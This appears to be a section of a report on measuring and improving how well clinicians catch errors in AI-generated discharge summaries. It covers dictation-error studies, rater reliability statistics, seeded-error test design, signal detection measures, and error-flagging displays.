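Older dictation software provides some of the best evidence that human review works. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) studied 217 notes that doctors at two US health organisations dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

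| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by the software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| Corrected by a transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the doctor | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Human review cut the share of notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. Transcriptionists reduced the number of errors by 427, and the signing doctors then reduced it by only another 20. The transcriptionists had the recording, and correcting the text was their job. A doctor who signs an AI scribe's draft may have a full schedule of patients and no recording to check, and no transcriptionist has corrected the draft first.

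The doctors removed about half of the errors that reached them. This supports having the signer review the note, but the same rate may not apply to AI-written notes. Dictation errors often leave odd wording, such as "cereal" for "serial" or "grown mass" for "groin mass", though "grown mass" still got into a signed note. Some were harder to notice, as when the software replaced Rapamune, a transplant drug, with verapamil, a heart drug. Language models rarely leave odd wording to alert the reader.

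Zhou and colleagues also found 16 signed notes that still contained the marks transcriptionists use for words they can't make out. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant. The marks make an omission very easy to see, so these notes are much better evidence of a superficial review than an AI draft that a doctor signed without changes.

### Corrections that come too late

In the dictation study, doctors took a median of 23 hours and 25 minutes to sign a note after it came back from the transcriptionist. The longest delay was 146 days. Other staff could read the unsigned notes, so a doctor might correct an error only after a colleague had acted on it. If the pneumonia patient's family doctor opens the draft summary on the afternoon the patient goes home and renews the bisoprolol at 5 mg, a correction the next morning comes too late to change that prescription.

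According to Atiku, guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner requires technical controls that flag unreviewed AI-generated content and prevent its disclosure until someone has verified it. A doctor therefore has to review a draft summary before colleagues can see it and act on it. But a doctor whose colleagues are waiting for the summary has a reason to approve it quickly.

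## Testing ratings against what users catch

Raters can agree on how detectable an AI error is and still be wrong, because they may share mistaken assumptions about the reader. Their agreement and the accuracy of their predictions therefore need separate tests. In the Geneva study, for example, reviewers had "good" agreement on detectability, but this doesn't show that a family doctor would miss the errors they scored as hard to notice.

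### How closely raters agree

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians each check the same 100 statements, and each calls 90 correct and 10 wrong. They give the same answer for 86. If they answered at random in those proportions, they would match on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. Most of the 86% agreement comes from statements both clinicians call correct, and they flag only three of the same statements as wrong.

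The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated, with the rest coming from disagreement between raters and other error. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms of it. Some describe the reliability of one rater's score and others the reliability of several raters' average, which is generally higher because individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, links the two. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k similar raters has a reliability of:

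k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, raters scored AI answers about recovery from back surgery. The ICC for accuracy was 0.25 for a single rater and 0.50 for the average of three, as the formula predicts.

In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), 31 clinicians in and around Ghent, Belgium, judged 30 AI summaries of discharge letters. For each summary, they answered 61 yes-or-no questions about layout and 33 about content, and gave an overall grade. The kappa between pairs of clinicians ranged from 0.07 to 0.56, with a median of 0.36. Yet the ICC for the layout and content questions together was 0.945, which would count as excellent under Koo and Li's guideline.

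Both figures can be correct because one probably describes a single clinician's ratings and the other the average of all 31. Deschepper and colleagues don't state which form of ICC they used, but if one clinician's reliability is 0.36, the formula gives 31 × 0.36 / (1 + 30 × 0.36) = 0.946 for the average of 31. The panel's average rating would then be very stable, even though any two members often disagreed.

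Deschepper and colleagues give another explanation, lopsided answers, which is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. About 88% of the answers on layout were "yes", and such an imbalance lowers kappa, as it did for the 100 statements. But the content questions had more balanced answers and still show the gap, with an ICC of 0.908 and a Fleiss' kappa (a version for many raters) of 0.22. The Spearman–Brown formula, run backwards, converts the panel's ICC of 0.908 to 0.24 for one clinician, and the overall grade's ICC of 0.776 to only 0.10.

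A hospital that plans to have one clinician score each error should therefore report the single-rater figure. If that figure is 0.36, the hospital would have to average six raters' scores to get above 0.75, the threshold for good reliability in Koo and Li's guideline. It should also measure absolute agreement rather than consistency. If one rater always scores two points above another, their scores are perfectly consistent, but on a scale tied to percentages they predict very different miss rates.

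Some disagreement in Ghent came from unclear instructions. Agreement on content was lowest for the medication section, partly because clinicians interpreted the instruction "show temporary medication" differently. In one case, a letter listed vitamin D on admission but not at discharge, and the AI summary called it "unchanged". Clinicians disagreed about whether that was a hallucination. They were judging whether the content was correct and had the original letter available. Raters who score detectability also have to imagine a reader, and they can disagree about what that reader would notice.

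### Scores from a clinic's own records

To test whether scores predict misses, a team needs a record of what people caught. Hospitals often have better data on how often failures happen than on how often staff notice them. *Is a weekly qualitative picket fence test sufficient* calculated occurrence from 16,855 logged tests on 11 radiotherapy machines, but relied on experts for the detection score. Published scores are a poor substitute for local data. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* gathered 475 high-risk failures with a risk priority number (RPN), but warns readers not to use the collected scores in any analysis because scales and definitions varied between the original studies.

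Kim and colleagues found a way to estimate detection from two successive checks. At their clinic, a physicist checks each radiotherapy plan at the start, and a second check follows in the first week of treatment. If each check catches the same share c of the errors that reach it, the second will find (1 − c) times as many as the first. So:

c = 1 − (errors found by the second check / errors found by the first)

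For errors in calculating the radiation dose, the first check found eight and the second found two, which makes c 75%. About 6% (0.25 × 0.25) would get past both checks, for a detection score of about 6. A published expert consensus had given a score of 4.7, which corresponds to about 2% going undetected. Ten recorded errors are too few to show that the experts were wrong, because their score would predict similar counts of about 8.5 errors for the first check and 1.1 for the second.

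The gap was much wider for faulty organ outlines, where the clinic's detection score was 10 and the experts' was 5. A score of 10 implies that each check caught no more than about 55% of the faulty outlines.

But the clinic logged trivial errors that the experts left out, so this comparison can't show whether the experts misjudged how hard errors are to notice. A hospital would have the same problem if it logged every misplaced comma in its AI summaries and used the resulting miss rate to test a panel's detectability rating for wrong doses.

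The formula also assumes that all errors of one type are equally easy to catch, a weakness that matters more for AI text. Suppose 100 summaries contain a wrong dose. In 50 of them the dose is absurd, and each check catches 90% of those. In the other 50 it is plausible, and each check catches 10%. The first check finds 50 errors and the second finds 9 more, so the formula gives c as 82% and implies that about 3% get past both checks. In fact, 41% do, nearly all of them plausible doses. On the radiotherapy scale, the team would record a 5 or 6 where the true score is 10.

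Results from other clinics vary just as widely. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which a second review found no further errors, which would mean a detection score of 1. In another, based on incident reports, reviewers caught only 38% of the errors that reached their check, which would mean a 10. A second review may find nothing because the first was excellent or because both miss the same kinds of errors.

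### Judging an error after seeing it

Clinic records take months to build up, so most teams will keep asking people for scores. A rater usually sees the error first and then estimates how hard it would have been to find. This order is a problem because, as *Hindsight Bias* (2012) describes, people believe an event was more predictable once they know it has happened. A rater who knows that the man with pneumonia should take 2.5 mg of bisoprolol will see the 5 mg in his summary as a mistake, and will find it hard to imagine reading it as a doctor who has no reason to question the dose.

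Breast screening has a close parallel. Some cancers are found between screening rounds, after readers passed the mammogram as clear, and radiologists then review the image to decide whether the cancer was visible. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study of such reviews. Radiologists who knew that the images came from women with these cancers called some of the images positive more often than radiologists who saw them during routine screening.

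Reviewers have found ways to reduce the bias. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists looked at each screening image before they saw the later diagnostic one, though they still knew that every woman had developed cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* included 90 normal mammograms so that its three radiologists would not assume there was always something to find.

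A team rating AI errors could combine the two methods. Each rater would get a batch of summaries, most of them correct, and write a prescription from each one. The team would then reveal the errors and ask for detectability scores. A rater who has just prescribed the wrong dose is less likely to call that error obvious, and the prescriptions are also evidence of which errors people catch.

Predictions of what other people will notice can be useful. In *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments*, participants estimated that other people would notice a conspicuous visual change about twice as often as a subtle one. Raters may therefore rank output-visible errors sensibly even if they overestimate how many readers notice each one. Conspicuousness is a poor guide to source-dependent errors, though, because a wrong "5 mg" is printed as clearly as a correct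 "2.5 mg".

### Designing a seeded-error test

A seeded-error test plants known errors in AI output and counts how many users catch. Researchers therefore know how many errors there were to find, which they can't learn from clinic records. Kim and colleagues cite a radiotherapy exercise of this kind. Its results implied a detection score of 10 for a single check, although staff caught some types of error often enough for those types to score as low as 6. A hospital could test AI discharge summaries in the same way.

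A test of the ratings should begin with a set of deliberately written errors that differ in how visible they are but would do the same harm. One dose change can supply all three types. Suppose the ward cut a patient's bisoprolol from 5 mg to 2.5 mg, and the family doctor's file still shows 5 mg.

- In the output-visible version, the summary's text reports the cut but its drug list still shows 5 mg.
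- In the source-dependent version, the text and the list both give 5 mg.
- In the omission, the summary doesn't mention bisoprolol at all.

A doctor who misses any of these errors will prescribe 5 mg. So if doctors catch one version more often than another, it is probably not because they take more care over more dangerous mistakes.

The errors then have to be inserted into the drafts. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a test of how well people work with AI, first instructed a language model to state a falsehood about the test materials. It refused all five times, and a model that refuses may explain why, which would reveal the planned error. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied. A clinician should check each draft against the patient's record and correct it before any errors are inserted. Otherwise, a doctor who finds an error the AI made itself will appear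 to have raised a false alarm.

Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because readers who keep finding mistakes stay suspicious. If 5% of summaries contain an error, 60 planted errors require 1,200 summaries. Testing three types of error under three kinds of access to the source, with 60 errors for each combination, would take 10,800 summaries. Most hospitals would have to limit the test to the one or two comparisons that could change a decision. They could also run most of the test at a higher error rate and use a smaller group at 5% to estimate how much the higher rate inflates the share of errors caught.

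To vary access, the researchers could randomly assign doctors to three groups. The first would get only the summary, the second could also open the hospital record with a click, and the third would have the record already open and be told to compare it with the summary. Software would log who opens the record. If the third group catches many more errors than the second, doctors with the link are missing errors mostly because they don't check the record. If the third group also does badly, making the record easier to open won't help much.

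The researchers also need to know whether doctors use an AI assistant to check the text. In trial runs by Peh and colleagues, a model given both a draft and its source corrected every error in all 10 runs of one task and all 5 runs of another. A doctor who pasted both documents into an assistant could do equally well without reading either. The test should allow this only if the doctor could do the same at work.

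Doctors should not know about the planted errors beforehand, since people search harder when they know there are mistakes to find. The researchers can truthfully describe the work as a study of how doctors use AI summaries, get consent on that basis and explain the planted errors afterwards. The mammography experiment similarly led radiologists to believe that its simulated suggestions came from a real product. The patients should also be simulated, because an error planted in real care could injure someone. The test will therefore differ from practice, since no patient is at risk and no colleague is waiting for an answer.

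Finally, the researchers should score users' decisions rather than their comments. A doctor who prescribes 2.5 mg, or rings the ward before prescribing, has caught the error even without reporting it. The test must also count queries about correct statements, because a doctor who questioned every dose would catch every wrong one but waste a lot of time. Peh and colleagues place true but surprising statements beside the errors for this reason. For example, a discharge summary could include an unusually high dose that the hospital had chosen deliberately.

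### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Signal detection theory separates a reader's ability to tell wrong statements from correct ones from their willingness to raise a query. A hit is an error that the reader catches, and a false alarm is a correct statement that the reader queries. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, −1 for 16% and −2 for 2.3%. Three invented doctors show why both rates matter:

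| Doctor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| B | 50% | 2.3% | 0 − (−2) = 2 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Doctors B and C miss the same share of errors, so a detectability score based on misses would be the same for both. But B can tell wrong statements from correct ones as well as A can, and wants stronger evidence before raising a query. An easier way to contact the ward might be enough for B. C queries wrong and correct statements equally often, so C needs better information, such as the hospital record.

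AI assistance can change how much evidence people consider sufficient without changing their overall performance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people evaluate hypotheses. Recommendations affected this threshold, while the hypothesis-driven approach left it close to where it was without AI. A test that reported only the share of correct decisions could miss this difference.

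Small tests often produce hit rates of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues recommend, adds half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of errors. A doctor who catches all five errors then has a hit rate of 5.5/6, or 92%. The same correction applies to false alarms.

This method is harder to apply to omissions because a researcher can count the correct statements in a summary but not everything it rightly leaves out. The team could instead measure false alarms as the share of complete summaries for which a doctor asks for something that isn't missing or isn't needed. The resulting d′ describes whole summaries, so the team can't compare it directly with a d′ for individual statements.

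### From a catch rate to a score

Suppose 60 family doctors take part in the test with the hospital record one click away. Each reads 20 summaries, one of which has the source-dependent bisoprolol error. Twenty-one doctors catch it, or 35%. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is:

0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 60) = 0.35 ± 0.12

The true rate is therefore probably between 23% and 47%. On the intensive-care scale, a catch rate of 35% scores 7, while 23% scores 8 and 47% scores 6. If a panel had given this error a 4, meaning that 60–70% of doctors would catch it, the test would be strong evidence that the panel was too optimistic. A score of 6 would be consistent with the result.

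On the radiotherapy scale, the whole interval scores 10, because even its lower end is a miss rate above 20%. Sixty planted errors are enough to establish that score but far too few to support a low one. To show with 95% confidence that doctors miss no more than 0.5% of errors, which scores 3, the hospital would need to plant about 600 errors and have doctors catch every one. If it planted only five and doctors caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%.

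The calculation also assumes that catches are independent. But if 12 doctors were each shown five errors, careful doctors would tend to catch several and hurried ones none. With a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same doctor, the 60 errors would provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. The interval would widen to roughly 17–53%, which corresponds to scores from 9 to 5. Recruiting more doctors improves the estimate more than giving each doctor more errors.

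Testing one error can show whether a panel's score for it is too high or too low. To check whether the panel ranks errors correctly, the hospital has to test several and compare the order of the panel's scores with the order of the measured miss rates. If the panel scores every error two points too low, the hospital can correct the scores by adding two to each, but adding a constant won't fix scores that are in the wrong order.

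### Incident logs as field evidence

A seeded-error test covers only the errors researchers think to plant. Logs of failures in ordinary use can include others. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analysed 22 incidents from eight weeks of running a personal AI agent, which did about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. In every incident, all the automated indicators looked normal for a period while the system was failing or after it had failed.

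In one case, a faulty character in collected text caused an error message, which the system stored as news. A language model then used the message to write a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". There was no crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the system's owner received the analysis in a routine digest.

The software had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, yet a person reading the output discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures. The clues included a digest that looked shallow and an analysis that never arrived. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the system's audit could not have fully prevented any of them. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem.

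The 70% is a share of the failures that somebody eventually found, so it is not a catch rate. People found about 15 of the 22 known failures. If another 20 were still undiscovered, people would have found about 15 of 42, or 36%. The log also leaves out errors that the automated tests caught before they became silent failures, which makes those tests look less effective than they were. The system had one unusually attentive owner, who set aside half an hour a week to read its output critically. Wu warns that the figure may not apply elsewhere.

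A log can still record how long each failure took to come to light, which most experiments don't measure. The failures in Wu's log went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The 13-hour failure blanked out every reply to the owner. A weekly review that contained leftover headings instead of content looked plausible enough at a glance to go unnoticed for weeks. Wu recommends that every incident report state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. A hospital that kept such a log for AI summaries could compare each delay with the deadline in its detectability rating. Its next seeded-error test could then include the failures that people had found too late.

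## Displays that point users to possible errors

A miss rate measured in a seeded-error test applies only to the display that the readers used. Suppose the discharge summary still lists bisoprolol at 5 mg, but the screen now shows the hospital record's line "reduce to 2.5 mg daily" next to that dose. The language model has made the same error, but the family doctor can now see it without opening anything. On the illustrative five-point scale, the error's score would fall from 5 to 1 or 2.

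### Colours for errors and omissions

MIT and the consulting firm Accenture ran a field experiment on displays of this kind, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that the participants were 140 research staff at Accenture. They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They started from ChatGPT's text and the prompts used to produce it, and could use as much or as little of the text as they liked.

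Purple marked text that matched the prompt, internal databases or public sources. Orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue marked material from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out, listed below the text. One group saw all three colours, another saw only orange and blue, and a third saw none.

| Display | Omissions found | Time compared with no colours |
|---|---|---|
| No colours | 17% | – |
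| Orange and blue | 54% | No significant difference |
| All three colours | 48% | 43% longer on the first task, 61% on the second |

The group without colours also missed more errors than the groups with them, by 31% on the first task and 10% on the second. Those relative figures can't be converted into detectability scores, but on the intensive-care scale the omissions score 9 with no colours, 6 with all three, and 5 with orange and blue.

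The experiment is better evidence of what good highlights can do than of whether software can produce them. The tool was hypothetical, and MIT Sloan Management Review reports that people helped an algorithm prepare the highlights. The omissions were also unusually easy to define, because the prompt listed what the text should contain. Accenture had an interest in the result, since one of its innovation centres had developed the tool.

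Participants who saw coloured highlights were no more likely than the others to say they had become more aware of what errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes MIT's Gosline, who takes this as a sign of overconfidence, but the participants may have been right. The highlights showed them where to look but may not have taught them what to look for, and they might miss as many errors as before if the highlights were removed.

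### Links that shorten the check

A source link can reduce the effort of verification enough to make more checks worthwhile, though it doesn't flag errors. *Traceable Text* (2024) tested links from individual phrases in an AI summary of a medical note to the matching passages in the note. When the summary contained a hallucination, readers answered questions about it correctly 70% of the time with the links and 12.5% without them. They took an average of 1.8 minutes with the links and 2.9 without. The questions required readers to inspect both texts, so the gain shows how much links help people who are already checking.

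Links to sources can be inconvenient to use. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) gave eight physicians AI summaries of heart-failure patients' records, with references at the bottom. The physicians valued the references for checking, but one suggestion was to show each source on hover so that readers wouldn't have to scroll down every time. Physicians relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions about the patients. Their accuracy was about the same with a summary (86.7%) as without one (88.1%). The researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show whether the references would have helped anyone catch one.

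Another design puts quoted evidence next to the claim and sorts it by whether it supports or contradicts the claim. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Gradients*, compared this design with a chatbot that answered questions about the same scientific papers. Fifteen students used each system for ten minutes to examine a claim, then rewrote the claim from memory. An evaluator who didn't know which system they had used scored the rewritten claims for factual correctness, and the average was 4.13 with the new display and 3.07 with the chatbot. One participant said that with the chatbot, "the onus was on me" to ask about contradictory evidence.

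These displays do little to help users notice that a summary has left out an allergy if the links start from the summary, because it has no phrase about allergies to link from. To help with omissions, the displays would also have to mark important passages in the record that the summary leaves out.

### Links that nobody opens

Links can make people more trusting even if they never check them. In an experiment with 4,927 US adults, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that reference links increased trust in AI search results by the same amount whether the links were valid or invalid. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that even random citations raised trust. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations, though people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

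Trust is only indirect evidence about missed errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured errors directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 US adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, and showed them an answer to each from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The AI's answer came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither.

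| Shown with the AI's answer | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources alone helped in both situations, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so these results are close to a best case.

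An explanation can also reveal an error by contradicting itself. One wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer's explanation was inconsistent, and 16.7% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations were inconsistent, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight such contradictions. This could help, since about 70% of participants accepted the wrong answer despite the contradiction.

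### Explanations that hide the error

Consistent explanations made participants in that experiment worse at rejecting wrong answers. *HoT* (2025) found a larger effect with highlights that connect facts in a question to the steps of the AI's answer. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to judge whether each answer to an arithmetic or reading question was correct, and half of the answers were wrong. The comparison version used the same answers without the highlights, so the AI's error rate was identical.

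Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 seconds without them. They recognised 84.5% of the correct answers, up from 78.8%, but only 54.8% of the wrong ones, down from 72.2%. On the intensive-care scale, the score for the wrong answers rises from 3 to 5.

The researchers argue that highlights would still increase the total number of correct judgements in practice, because AI answers are usually right. By their figures, this is true if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. At 95% accuracy, for every 1,000 answers, users with highlights would wrongly reject about 54 fewer correct answers but accept about nine more wrong ones. If the answers are drug doses, the harm from accepting more wrong ones would outweigh the benefit of rejecting fewer correct ones.

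The orange highlights gave readers a reason to doubt a particular statement, while the highlights in *HoT* made each step look well supported. But readers may not interpret colours as designers intend. Li and Aral found that highlighting the AI's confidence reduced trust whether that confidence was high or low.

Giving arguments on both sides may work better. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed participants AI answers to hard science and mathematics questions that most participants couldn't solve. Half the answers were wrong. The last column of the table gives d′, calculated here from the published rates, counting the rejection of a wrong answer as a hit.

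| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But all three additions improved this ability when measured by d′. The one-sided argument also made people more willing to accept any answer, so they still accepted more wrong ones. With 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, gaps of four or seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

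### Flags with a limit on missed errors

*CARE* replaces hand-prepared highlights with automatic flags and limits how many errors go unflagged. It flags sentences in a medical summary in red if the source may not support them, and important sentences in the source in blue if the summary may have left them out.

A language model can score how well the source supports each sentence, but somebody still has to decide which scores deserve a flag. CARE makes that decision by calibration, using documents whose errors are already labelled:

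1. GPT-5 labels the errors in a set of summaries.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, rates each sentence five times, and the average becomes a score between 0 and 1.
3. For each possible threshold, the software counts the documents in which at least one unsupported sentence would go unflagged.
4. It chooses the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfies this condition:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration documents, k is the number with an unflagged unsupported sentence, and α is the highest acceptable risk. With 99 documents and a limit of 15%, k can be at most 14. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next document as a miss, as a safety margin. If that document comes from the same mix as the others, the average chance that it contains an unflagged unsupported sentence is at most 15%.

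Omissions need two thresholds, because a source sentence gets a blue flag only if it seems both important and missing. CARE tests pairs of thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with those that flag the most. It stops at the first pair for which the data can't rule out too many misses, then uses the successful pair that produces the fewest flags. This gives 95% confidence that, on average, at most 15% of a document's omissions go unflagged. It takes at least 19 calibration documents, even if none contains a miss, because 0.85¹⁹ is the first power of 0.85 below 5%. The two thresholds need to be calibrated together, because the unflagged share rose to between 19% and 50% when the researchers calibrated importance alone and then added an untested threshold for coverage.

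These guarantees assume that new documents resemble the calibration set, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the system on its own records. They hold on average and may not hold for a particular group of patients. They also depend on GPT-5's labels of what counts as an error. On a small set of notes from doctor–patient conversations, the share of omissions that the system failed to flag was 3.3% according to GPT-5's labels, but 6.7% according to one clinician's and 21.0% according to another's.

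In tests on five sets of documents, both risks stayed below 15% on average. The red flags covered 8–24% of summary sentences, which a reader could reasonably check. The blue flags covered 26–29% of source sentences in the two sets of shorter documents, but 62–72% in the three sets of longer ones. In one hospital's discharge records, they covered an average of 236 out of about 359 sentences, and a doctor who has to read two-thirds of a record gains little from the flags. The guarantee also limits only the share of omissions that go unflagged, so most long documents still had at least one unflagged omission.

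Three clinicians then carried out 75 reviews, some with the flags and some without. The share of omissions that either the clinician or a flag identified rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and review time hardly changed (11.4 minutes without flags and 11.3 with them). But the 79.0% counts every flagged omission, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. Editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without flags, according to an automated check. Clinicians also edited unsupported sentences at similar rates with and without a red flag. The flags brought more errors to clinicians' attention, but there is no good evidence yet that they improved the final summaries.

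### Errors that the tool leaves unflagged

The main objection to flags is that readers may assume unflagged text is safe and read it less carefully. Errors that the tool misses would then be harder to catch than without the tool.

The clinician study is somewhat reassuring because clinicians still found about half of the omissions that had no flag, close to the 50.4% of omissions they found when working unaided. The flags alone covered 56.7% of the omissions, and clinicians found another 22.3% out of the remaining 43.3%. But three clinicians whose task was to look for omissions may not behave like a busy doctor, and the British mammogram readers did much worse with AI prompts on the cancers that the AI had missed.

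An invented example shows when the loss would outweigh the gain. A detector flags 80 of every 100 errors. Doctors catch 45% of all errors without it. With it, they catch 85% of the flagged errors, but their catch rate for the other 20 falls from 45% to 15%. The total caught is:

(0.80 × 85%) + (0.20 × 15%) = 68% + 3% = 71%

The flags help here. Even if doctors caught none of the unflagged errors, they would still catch 68% of all errors, compared with 45% without flags. On the intensive-care scale, the overall score improves from 6 to 3. But that 3 combines a 2 for flagged errors with a 9 for unflagged ones, so a worksheet should list the two separately.

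Careful readers have more to lose. Suppose a pharmacist who compares the summary with the drug chart line by line catches 80% of errors unaided. If u is the pharmacist's catch rate for unflagged errors once the flags are on, the break-even point is:

68% + (0.20 × u) = 80%, so u = 60%

If the catch rate for unflagged errors falls below 60%, the pharmacist does better without the flags. If it fell in the same proportion as the mammogram readers' rate (from 71% to 39%), it would drop from 80% to about 44%, and the pharmacist would catch about 77% of all errors. If the pharmacist acted on 95% of the flagged errors instead of 85%, however, the break-even rate would drop from 60% to 20%. So when readers dismiss more correct flags, for example because they see many false ones, they must catch more of the unflagged errors for the flags to help.

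A detector that finds 80% of unsupported additions is realistic. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test of hallucination detection across several tasks, a detector found at least part of 74.9% of the human-labelled hallucinations. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of the missed passages as labelling mistakes. If those classifications and the labels on the detected passages are correct, the detector found at least part of about 89% of the real hallucinations.

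The break-even calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. In the doctors' case, the flags reduce the number of missed errors from 44 to 12 among the 80 flagged errors, but increase it from 11 to 17 among the 20 unflagged ones. If the unflagged errors were on average more than about five times as harmful as the flagged ones (32 / 6), the flags would do more harm than good, even though doctors would catch more errors in total. This could happen if the detector easily found errors in dates and ward names but often missed errors in doses and allergies.

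A hospital can test whether flags make doctors miss other errors by planting some that the tool doesn't flag and comparing how many of them doctors catch with the flags on and off. The MIT and Accenture experiment included unhighlighted errors, but MIT Sloan Management Review gives no separate result for them. If doctors catch fewer with the flags on, the hospital could hide the flags until the doctor has read the summary once. The first reading would then be the same as without the tool, but the doctor would have to look at the summary a second time.
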